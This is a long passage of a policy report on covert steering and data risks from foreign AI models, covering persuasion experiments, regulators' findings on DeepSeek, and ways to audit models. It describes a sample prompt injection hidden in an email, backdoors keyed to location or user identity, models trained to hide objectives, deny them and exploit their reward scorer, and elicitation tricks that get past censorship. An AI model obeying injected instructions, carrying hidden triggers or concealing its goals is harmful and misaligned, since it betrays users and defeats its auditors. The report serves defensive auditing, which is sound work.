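All these experiments gave people a task that exposed them to the slant. The best evidence on everyday use suggests that a slanted assistant has little effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever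 the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's views vary. The social media result comes from a smaller test during the first four weeks, in which the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be either positive or balanced.

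| What users experienced | Shift in views |
|---|---|
| One open argument about basic income | 0.36 |
| Hidden slant while discussing social media | 0.168 |
| Hidden slant on basic income, among those it reached | 0.068 |
| Hidden slant on basic income, average for all assigned to it | 0.034 |

The average effect was tiny partly because the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Passing mentions also had a weak effect. The users they reached moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open argument. The chatbot's sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

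Repeated contact didn't seem to increase the effect either. Weekly surveys showed no build-up over time. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their beliefs shifted no further. The effect was 0.099 among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous week. This suggests that the effect faded quickly, but the evidence is weak because people weren't randomly assigned to these groups.

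Some evidence from outside politics suggests that people defer to an AI they encounter repeatedly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged across 300 trials whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy. When a biased AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. But they saw the AI's answer to the same question seconds after giving their own, which is very different from hearing about basic income a couple of times in two months.

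The 0.034 figure probably understates the effect of the kind of slant that tests have found in Chinese models. The chatbot in the main experiment had to bring up a subject unprompted. A model that gives Beijing's account of Taiwan does so after the user asks about Taiwan, so the whole answer is on the subject. The social media test is a better guide to that situation. Its effect was 0.168, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. That result may still overstate the effect on ordinary users, because the researchers paid people to have the conversation.

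### Noticing the slant, and being warned about it

Individual users are bad at noticing that an assistant is slanted. In the mayor experiment, 54% of people with a slanted model said it was probably or definitely biased. In the bookshop experiment, only 14.6% noticed anything when the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. Users of Velez and colleagues' slanted chatbot rated it 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than other users rated theirs. A company could detect that difference by surveying thousands of users, but a single user could learn little from it.

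Hiding the slant makes it less effective. Compared with neutral descriptions, open promotion raised the share of the book buyers who chose a sponsored title by 34 percentage points, while hidden promotion raised it by 14. The effect was therefore about 60% smaller when the promotion was hidden.

Fisher and colleagues found that participants who recognised the assistant's bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, although the sample was too small to rule out that recognising the bias offered modest protection.

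Warnings have made chatbots less persuasive, though by different amounts in different experiments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Telling people that the model was biased against their party cut its effect by 28%. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Telling people that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively cut belief change by 48%.

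A warning plus a "Sponsored" label lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in attitudes among people who used the biased writing assistants.

One explanation is that warnings help people argue back. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who received the strongest warning wrote more and disputed more. Users can dispute a claim made in a debate, but a suggested phrase or an omitted fact gives them no claim to dispute. If that's right, a notice saying which country's model the council uses would help least against the kinds of slant that are hardest to notice. The warnings also differed in wording, so this remains a guess.

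Warnings also have a drawback. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was passing on the consensus among economists, and the warning made people less willing to accept it.

### From one user to a whole population

A slanted assistant's average effect on a population is the share of people it reaches multiplied by how far their views move. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users ask about a subject and slanted answers move their views by 2 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift over all users is then 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 point, too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

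The share of conversations on a given topic may be lower in real use. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Around 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues. But a topic that comes up in few conversations can still reach many users, because each person has many conversations. In the eight-week experiment, basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations but reached 60% of users.

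An average also gives every user equal weight. In a ministry where 10,000 people use the same assistant, 20 might work on policy towards the provider's country. If slanted answers moved only those 20, by 10 points each, the ministry's average would move by just 0.02 points, but those 20 would write the briefings that ministers read. An analyst could also pass on a slant without changing her own opinion, by copying a summary that leaves out an inconvenient fact. The experiments above tested members of the public, and it's unclear whether specialists would be harder to influence because they know more or easier because they use the assistant for more of their work.

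The effect on votes has to be calculated separately, because most people who move 2 points on a scale won't change sides. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, 5% of them ask the assistant about it, and slanted answers make 2% of those people switch sides. That moves 1,000 votes from one side to the other, which changes the margin by 2,000. This would reverse a result decided by 1,500 votes but not one decided by 50,000.

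The field experiment doesn't rule out an effect that large. When Velez and colleagues treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote, they estimated that the hidden slant moved it by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That range includes both zero and shifts large enough to decide many elections. All the participants regularly used the slanted chatbot, whereas many people in any real electorate would not.

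### How far the sceptics are right

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that a slanted assistant could change a country's politics. Even when a chatbot argues openly, more than half of its effect disappears within a month. Voters also hear from newspapers, campaigns, friends and other chatbots, while most experiments measure opinion straight after a conversation with one chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would voluntarily sit through the long, fact-heavy discussions that were most persuasive in their study.

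These points matter less when the target is a decision instead of a lasting opinion. The slant in a budget or purchasing recommendation only has to last until someone signs it. Competing sources also matter less on an obscure subject, where the assistant may be the only source anyone consults. Basic income was a fairly favourable subject for the persuader because few Americans have firm views on it, yet the hidden effect was still small. Mass persuasion on a well-known controversy therefore looks even less promising.

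Another weakness is the reliance on survey answers, since moving a slider has no consequences for the respondent. The bookshop experiment partly addresses this by measuring a choice. People steered towards a sponsored book were about as likely as others to keep it when offered a dollar instead, though giving up a dollar is a much smaller decision than changing a vote.

The risk of exposure should deter a commercial provider. After eight weeks, users of the slanted chatbot were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used and trusted it as much as the control group did. When Salvi and colleagues told book buyers what the chatbot had been doing, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups it had tried to persuade. A government that ordered the steering might care less about lost customers than the company would. And if the slant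 came from downloaded weights, residents would probably blame the council, whose logo they see.

For a government that wants to persuade millions of foreigners, running its own chatbots and having them argue is easier than slanting somebody else's assistant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. This requires no secret cooperation from a provider, and it uses sustained argument, which worked far better than passing mentions. Slanting an assistant makes more sense for reaching people who rely on one at work but would never talk to a stranger's chatbot.

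## How user data can reach the provider or its government

People who rely on an assistant at work also share work documents with it. Suppose a council housing officer pastes in a tenant's letter about damp and asks for a summary. The letter includes the tenant's name, her address and her son's asthma diagnosis. Who else can read it depends mainly on who hosts the model.

### Where the letter goes

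If the officer uses the provider's own app, her phone encrypts the letter and sends it to the provider's servers, which have to decrypt it so the model can summarise it. The provider can then store the letter alongside her account details and past conversations. DeepSeek's privacy policy of early 2025 covered prompts, answers, email addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and device details, all stored in China, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* (2025).

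The provider's staff and contractors may be able to read the letter, and the Chinese state can demand it under its intelligence and security laws. If the provider offers the service to people in the European Union, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives the tenant rights over her data, but European regulators have little power over a company with no office or staff in Europe.

If the council's own assistant calls the provider's service over the internet, the provider receives the letter, which names the tenant, but not the officer's phone details. The council's contract may forbid the provider to store the text or train on it, but the council has no practical way to check. Some deployers reach models through a routing company, which can also keep a copy.

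Downloaded weights can't send the letter anywhere by themselves, because they are a file of numbers. A separate program loads the numbers, converts the letter into tokens, and does many multiplications to pick each token of the summary. None of those steps opens a network connection. Code that comes with the weights is another danger, since files in some older formats can run commands when a program loads them. The council's security staff could look for such code as they would for any other malicious software.

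### When the assistant can act

Many assistants can now browse the web, send messages or run code. The model only produces text, but the program around it treats some of that text as commands. If the model writes a web address that contains the tenant's name and the program opens it, whoever runs that website receives the name. Even an ordinary search for the council's duties at the tenant's address reveals to the search company where she lives.

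A provider could train a model to leak data this way when it meets a trigger, as Hu and colleagues did in an experiment with company file paths. Outsiders can also cause a leak without the provider's help. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant will read. For example, an email to the council could include a line in white text telling the assistant to forward the last ten letters from tenants to an outside address. The model receives the officer's request and the attacker's line as one stream of text, and may follow both.

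In CAISI's tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it evaluated, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, NIST reported in September 2025. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details, all in a simulated environment. NIST's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, so the twelvefold difference could mean 12% compared with 1%, or 60% compared with 5%, and an agent that fails 60% of the time is close to unusable. The models are also more than a year old.

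Third parties can exploit this weakness, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek intended anything. A provider that wanted private access would do better with a secret trigger than with a flaw that any criminal can exploit. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into resisting these attacks. The downloaded weights have the same weakness, so a council that hosts such a model itself and connects it to email would also be exposed.

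### What regulators found

In public debate about Chinese apps, people often confuse three things: data collection that a company discloses in its privacy policy, careless security, and covert exfiltration (secretly transferring data out of a system without its owner's permission). Regulators have mostly dealt with disclosed collection, along with some sharing that DeepSeek should have disclosed but didn't.

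South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that DeepSeek sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The transfers took place between 15 January and 15 February 2025. One recipient, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, is a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It received the full text of users' prompts.

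DeepSeek responded that Volcano Engine is legally separate from ByteDance, and said it needed the transfers for security and to improve its interface. The commission said neither purpose required entire prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

The commission also told the company to delete the data it had already transferred. DeepSeek accepted at least part of the recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, and the app returned to Korean stores on 28 April. The company had already added a setting that lets users keep their prompts out of training. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as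 concluded on 27 November 2025.

DeepSeek's privacy policy had listed users' "keystroke patterns or rhythms", which could help identify a person by how they type, among the data it collected, and this claim was widely repeated. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that DeepSeek told Korean inspectors it had drafted this passage before deciding what to collect, and had never gathered such data. That is the company's own account, but a privacy policy shows what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more or less than what it does.

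When Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek about data storage, the company replied that it had never planned to enter the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The authority rejected this in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025) because people in Italy could still use the website. It ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, citing poor information for users, storage in China without proper safeguards and the lack of a representative in the EU. The authority based its finding about storage on DeepSeek's own privacy policy.

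Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the website remained available after the order and that people who already had the app could keep using it. Christakis and Raj report that the ban was still in force a year later. Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on ‘hallucination’ risks* (2026) reports that a separate Italian case ended in April 2026, when DeepSeek promised the consumer regulator that it would warn users about false answers. That settlement didn't lift the data ban.

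The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) declared DeepSeek's transfers of user data to China unlawful. The GDPR allows such transfers only if the data will have equivalent protection abroad, and the commissioner said DeepSeek had offered no convincing evidence of that. In May 2025 she asked the company to withdraw its apps, stop the transfers or make them lawful. When it did none of these, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The app was still available in both companies' German stores in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj.

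Christakis and Raj also dispute part of her legal reasoning. They argue that, under European guidelines, data a foreign company collects directly from users doesn't count as a "transfer", so the article she relied on may not apply. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, including security and transparency, so the dispute affects which part of the GDPR applies more than whether users had adequate protection.

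No regulator in these three cases reported that the Chinese government had read anyone's conversations. The Berlin commissioner was concerned that Chinese authorities have extensive legal rights of access.

### Careless security and suspicious code

On 29 January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz reported finding a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million records, including chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems, and an intruder could have taken full control of it without a password. DeepSeek closed it within half an hour of hearing from Wiz, according to the Center for Internet Security. The exposure was due to carelessness, but foreign intelligence services could have used it as easily as anyone else.

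The following month, NowSecure, an American company that tests mobile apps, found that DeepSeek's iPhone app switched off an iPhone protection against unencrypted connections. The app sent some registration and device data without encryption, so someone on the same network could read it. When it did encrypt data, it sometimes used an outdated method with the key written into the app. NowSecure also found that data was going to Volcano Engine, which the Korean commission later confirmed. The encryption flaws are better evidence of haste than of espionage, because a company trying to collect data secretly would have no reason to let others on the network read it too.

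The closest finding to covert exfiltration is a set of hidden links in the code of DeepSeek's website that could send user data to China Mobile, a state-controlled phone company that regulators have barred from operating in the United States. Ivan Tsarynny, who runs the security company Feroot, found the links by decrypting parts of the code. Other experts who checked the code for the Associated Press confirmed that DeepSeek's login system contains a link to China Mobile. One of them saw no data being transferred in his tests, but thought the transfer was probably active for some users or some login methods.

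The researchers found code that could send data, but they didn't observe it doing so. The Center for Internet Security calls the code an apparently intentional backdoor, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The code may simply have been part of a login page built for Chinese customers, since Chinese apps commonly check a user's phone number with the phone company at login.

In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published the results of testing five Chinese AI apps (DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao) against 15 indicators of risky data practices, such as demanding a user's location, collecting screenshots and forcing users to accept unreasonable terms. Each app failed between 8 and 11 indicators, and DeepSeek failed the fewest. These results are a good reason to keep the apps off official phones. American apps would need to be tested the same way to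 show whether Chinese ones are different, since many popular apps everywhere ask for more access than they need. The results also don't apply to downloaded weights, because the bureau tested the apps.

### Users' requests sent to a competitor

The clearest allegation that providers secretly passed on users' data came in September 2026, and the data went to an American company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of feeding their users' conversations into its model Claude so that they could train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation.

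| Company | What it did with users' requests, according to Anthropic | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Answered them with Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's and saved at least some exchanges for training | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days |
| DeepSeek | Answered selected users' requests with Claude | An unstated part of 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days |
| Xiaomi | Saved conversations with its own models and later replayed them through Claude | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days |

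Some of the material was extremely sensitive. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to analyse one person's movements. A DeepSeek user's requests exposed working login details for a Russian government database. Many other exchanges, which came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, contained names, email addresses and company data. If a council had used one of these models through such a service, its tenants' letters could have been passed on in the same way.

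Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the traffic it used to identify them. Anthropic also doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek didn't reply to an inquiry outside office hours.

China's internet regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation, then opened an investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned their staff, according to a report by The Information relayed in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). By 22 September, the regulator hadn't decided on any penalty.

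If Anthropic is right, providers have already moved users' data covertly and on a large scale. But they did it to save on research costs, and they exposed Chinese state secrets to an American company, so the Chinese government is unlikely to have ordered this. It also differs from extracting data from a computer that someone else runs, which nobody has publicly shown a model provider doing. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government has read foreign users' conversations with an AI model, but this is only weak reassurance because Chinese intelligence law requires secrecy.

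Choosing an American model doesn't necessarily keep data away from Chinese companies. Anthropic says intermediaries logged and sold conversations with Claude, and SenseTime bought the transcripts from vendors. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect users' conversations with them. A council that bought discounted access to Claude from such a reseller could unknowingly supply a Chinese lab with training data.

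### Steering aimed at particular people

Stored conversations could also help a provider decide whom to steer. Someone who uses an assistant every day for a year reveals her job, her opinions and what she is working on. The provider could search its records for officials who deal with port contracts, tag their accounts, and add a steering instruction to the system prompt for those accounts only. Everyone else, including journalists and testers, would get the ordinary assistant. If the model ran from downloaded weights outside the provider's servers, the provider would have no stored conversations to search.

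If Anthropic's account is accurate, DeepSeek has already built a similar system for another purpose. Its servers checked incoming requests for text that revealed which coding tool a person was using, tagged those users, and sent some of their requests to Claude instead of DeepSeek's own model. The users had no indication of the switch. DeepSeek wanted training data rather than political influence, but the same system could select people by what they write about instead of by their software.

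There is no public evidence that any provider has used stored conversations to give selected people politically slanted answers. Ablove and colleagues compared countries, so they could not have detected treatment that varied with a person's history.

User data would probably be more useful for choosing whom to target than for tailoring arguments to them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a chatbot's arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. An intelligence agency might read prompts instead of trying to steer users. A ministry's prompts would reveal what its officials know and what worries them, and the officials couldn't detect the surveillance from the assistant's answers because those wouldn't change.

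### American providers and foreign governments

A German or Brazilian agency that uses an American provider's service also sends its documents to a foreign company, and the CLOUD Act and Section 702 give the American government ways to obtain them. Evidence of this kind of access is firmer for the United States than for China, though it does not involve AI models. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the National Security Agency using Section 702 to collect foreigners' emails and chats from companies such as Microsoft and Google.

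Anthropic's findings about distillation also show how much an American provider can learn about foreign governments. Its investigators found a tool for a Chinese police force that compared people's movements with police records. In another case, they learned from a scientist's conversations with Claude that the work was part of a state-supported research programme. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities "where appropriate", but does not name them. It was looking for misuse by people it bars from its service, which a German ministry with a contract would not be. Anthropic would still be technically able to read the ministry's text, so the ministry's protection comes from the contract and Anthropic's policies.

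Contracts that forbid storage can reduce this risk, because a provider can't hand over old text that it hasn't kept. Without such a contract, a court can make the provider keep text that users want deleted. In May 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order didn't cover business customers whose contracts already ruled out storage.

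European regulators have also acted against American providers. According to Christakis and Raj, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed the fine. In 2023, however, the EU formally recognised data protection as adequate for American companies that join a certification scheme, which it has never done for China. This recognition makes transfers to those companies lawful, but the American government keeps its powers to obtain the data.

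For confidentiality, the host's country can matter more than the model developer's. If a German agency runs Alibaba's Qwen on an American company's cloud, Alibaba receives none of the users' data, but an American court could order the cloud company to hand over whatever it has stored.

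## How steering can be detected and what tests miss

The council can check a contract to see who hosts its model, but it has to run tests to find out whether the answers are slanted. If it calls a provider's service over the internet, it can only send requests and read what comes back. If it holds the weights, it can also control exactly what text the model continues, record the model's internal activity and compare the model with others.

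### Tests that need only the answers

Suppose the council's purchasing officers use the assistant to summarise companies' bids, and someone worries that it favours bidders from China, the provider's home country. A paired-prompt test can check this. Testers invent many bids, each with a stated weakness such as a late delivery on an earlier contract. They make two versions of every bid, identical except that the company is Chinese in one and South Korean in the other. They ask for a summary of each version in a fresh conversation, then count how many summaries leave out the weakness for each nationality.

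How many bids they need depends on the size of the difference they want to catch. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of answers in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. The sample needed grows quickly as the difference gets smaller.

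| True rates of slanted answers | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |

Say the council tests 4,000 bids, and the assistant omits the weakness for 12% of the Chinese bidders and 10% of the South Korean ones. It omits the weakness from both summaries in 200 pairs, only from the Chinese bidder's in 280, and only from the South Korean bidder's in 200. Only the 480 pairs with different outcomes help show whether nationality matters. If it made no difference, they would split about evenly, 240 each way, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual split is 40 away from even, or 3.65 standard deviations. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 3,000 tests.

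So the assistant treats the two nationalities differently, by about one extra omission for every 50 Chinese bids, but the council still doesn't know whether it favours Chinese bidders or is hard on South Korean ones. To resolve this kind of ambiguity, Liu and colleagues added a third version of each request, set in an invented place. If bidders from an invented country also get a 10% omission rate, the assistant is favouring Chinese companies. The council could then run the same bids through a French and an American model. A similar gap in those models would suggest a shared cause, such as training text from the web.

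The calculation assumes 4,000 separate bids. If the testers wrote only 400 and asked for ten summaries of each, summaries of the same bid would tend to resemble each other and add less information. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the 4,000 summaries would give about as much information as 1,080 independent ones. Yang and colleagues allowed for this kind of correlation by treating all answers about one image as a single cluster when they calculated their margins of error.

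Testers also have to read 8,000 summaries. Researchers usually give this job to other language models and check a sample by hand, which works well for refusals. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers code every response, and the results agreed almost perfectly with those of human coders on the 480 responses that people also coded (0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Framing is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues' judge models missed more than half of the slanted answers, even though each had to support its labels with exact quotations. If the council's judge caught only 45% of the omissions and raised no false alarms, true rates of 10% and 12% would appear as 4.5% and 5.4%. The council would need about 9,100 answers per group to detect the difference. It would also have to hide the bidder's nationality from the judge, because the judge may be slanted too.

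Steering can depend on who the user is as well as on the subject. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes backdoors that react to a location such as Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses, one of four languages or a formal style of writing. The location and the internet address appear in the system prompt, so a tester who changes only the question would never trigger those backdoors. The council can test for them in its own assistant by putting false user details into the system prompt. To test a provider's app, it would need real accounts in several places, and even those couldn't match the account of an officer who has used the app every day for a year.

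A trigger can also combine several features. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to favour redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. Testing every combination of 20 topics, 10 locations, 5 languages and 2 writing styles would take 2,000 tests. At 3,800 answers each, that is 7.6 million answers for each version of the prompt.

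To catch later changes to a remote service, the council can send comparable requests every week. About 200 answers a week would usually reveal a rise from 10% to 20%, but detecting a rise to 12% would take 3,800. If the council applies the 5% standard every week, it can expect two or three false alarms a year, so it should repeat the test with new requests before accusing anyone. It should also keep the requests secret and mix them with ordinary traffic. Otherwise the host could recognise them and keep answering them with the old model.

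### Drawing out withheld knowledge

A model that repeats an official account may still have learned the facts it leaves out. Someone who holds the weights has several ways to extract those facts. The simplest is prefilling, in which the tester writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. A model that has learned to open with a denial may continue truthfully if the tester has written a truthful opening.

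Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested several methods of drawing out censored knowledge from Chinese models. They wrote 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests, and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored American model's answers. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered each question ten times in the ordinary way, its answers included 26% of the facts. After the researchers retrained it to be honest about unrelated subjects, ten answers to each question included 73%. The retraining data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model.

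Two of the best methods needed no retraining. One was to put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question. The other was to drop the usual chat format and give the model a document to continue. In the document, a censored Chinese AI refuses a question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B.

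Other methods failed. Making the models write the user's side of the conversation produced less honest text than simply asking the question. When asked whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones. No method got rid of all the falsehoods.

A Chinese judge model may still be able to detect Chinese censorship. The censored models could classify their own answers as true or false almost as accurately as an uncensored model could, provided the researchers presented the answers as another model's work.

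These methods suit censorship better than most kinds of steering. Testers need to know which facts should appear, and a model that favors one bidder over another may not be withholding any facts. The censorship seems to have been fairly shallow, because even retraining on ordinary chat examples made the answers more truthful. A provider that wanted to hide something could train the model to resist these methods.

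### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers have tested whether auditors can find an objective that a model was trained to hide. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training. For example, the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit its objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only send requests to the model, and it failed.

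A council that calls a provider's service has the same limited access as the losing team. Downloading the weights would help, but the council would still lack the training data, which the winning teams searched for clues. Asking the model directly helps little. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that an open copy of the Anthropic model disclosed its behaviour 0% of the time in a simple audit.

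The four-team experiment tested only one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 56 models built to have hidden behaviours, 14 in all, and uses an AI agent as the auditor. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was giving purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and balanced feedback to everyone else. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

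| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because the adjusted models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the agent chased these false leads.

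Of these behaviours, the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers is the closest to steering a chosen group. The agent rarely found it through conversation, and none of the tools that examined internal activity helped. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of its 16 attempts on two of the models. The same technique had failed on the censored Qwen models, so an auditor can't rely on any one method.

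Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Against the hardest group, trained on examples of the behaviour and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. A provider would presumably choose the training that was hardest to detect. The success rates are also less useful than they look, because the agent must make ten guesses even about a clean model, and the council would have to check each one.

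### Reading the model's internal activity

At each step of processing text, a model calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. To build a lie detector, researchers record a model's activations while it makes true and false statements, then train a probe to tell the two apart.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations and tested them on answers to Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions. On all but the smallest of six models, the probes scored the false answer higher in at least 98% of pairs of one false and one truthful answer. The researchers left out every answer that wasn't clearly false or clearly truthful, so the task would be harder for the council than these results suggest. The probes are also designed to detect only statements that the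 model itself treats as false, and a summary that omits a bidder's late delivery may contain none.

Another of their experiments shows how an audit can miss targeted steering. They trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt said the user was a business customer. The model denied having this goal whenever asked. With its threshold set to flag 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers. When the system prompt said the user was on the free plan, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials, no better than chance. The model may not have treated the denial as false in that setting because it had learned to behave like the original model there. If the council tests an assistant through a free trial account, it may learn nothing about how the assistant treats paying government customers.

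Earlier results for models trained to lie were much worse. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to deny a hidden belief or behaviour that they acknowledged in their written reasoning. Two kinds of activation probe and a method based on word probabilities averaged 81% to 85% accuracy on models told to lie, but scored between 50% and 65% on the 13 trained models, where guessing would score 50%. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, but the researchers had selected models whose lies showed up in that reasoning.

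Hollinsworth and colleagues did better on seven models of this kind, probably because of more varied training data, though their probe still failed on one. They also used a different measure of success, checking only whether false denials scored higher than honest ones, whereas an auditor has to choose a cut-off and act on it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, and the newer probes haven't been tested enough to overturn that conclusion.

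Probes can also miss a backdoor because they look for the wrong pattern. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a trigger that makes a model change language. During most of the middle and later stages of processing, language probes still classified the text as English, even though the signal to switch was already present. A probe for pro-government sentiment could similarly miss a political trigger until the model was about to answer.

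### Searching for triggers

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or its effect. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. When given only the formatting that normally opens a conversation, a model often writes out fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from this output and tests each one in ordinary prompts. A string looks like a trigger if the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and the model's answer becomes unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because a fragment is often enough to set off the backdoor.

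The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It did less well with backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the response varies, and found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files and may miss other kinds of backdoor, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

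Covert political steering is close to the worst case for this scanner because the slanted answers would differ from one question to the next, and the trigger could be a meaning instead of a specific phrase. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised its training examples.

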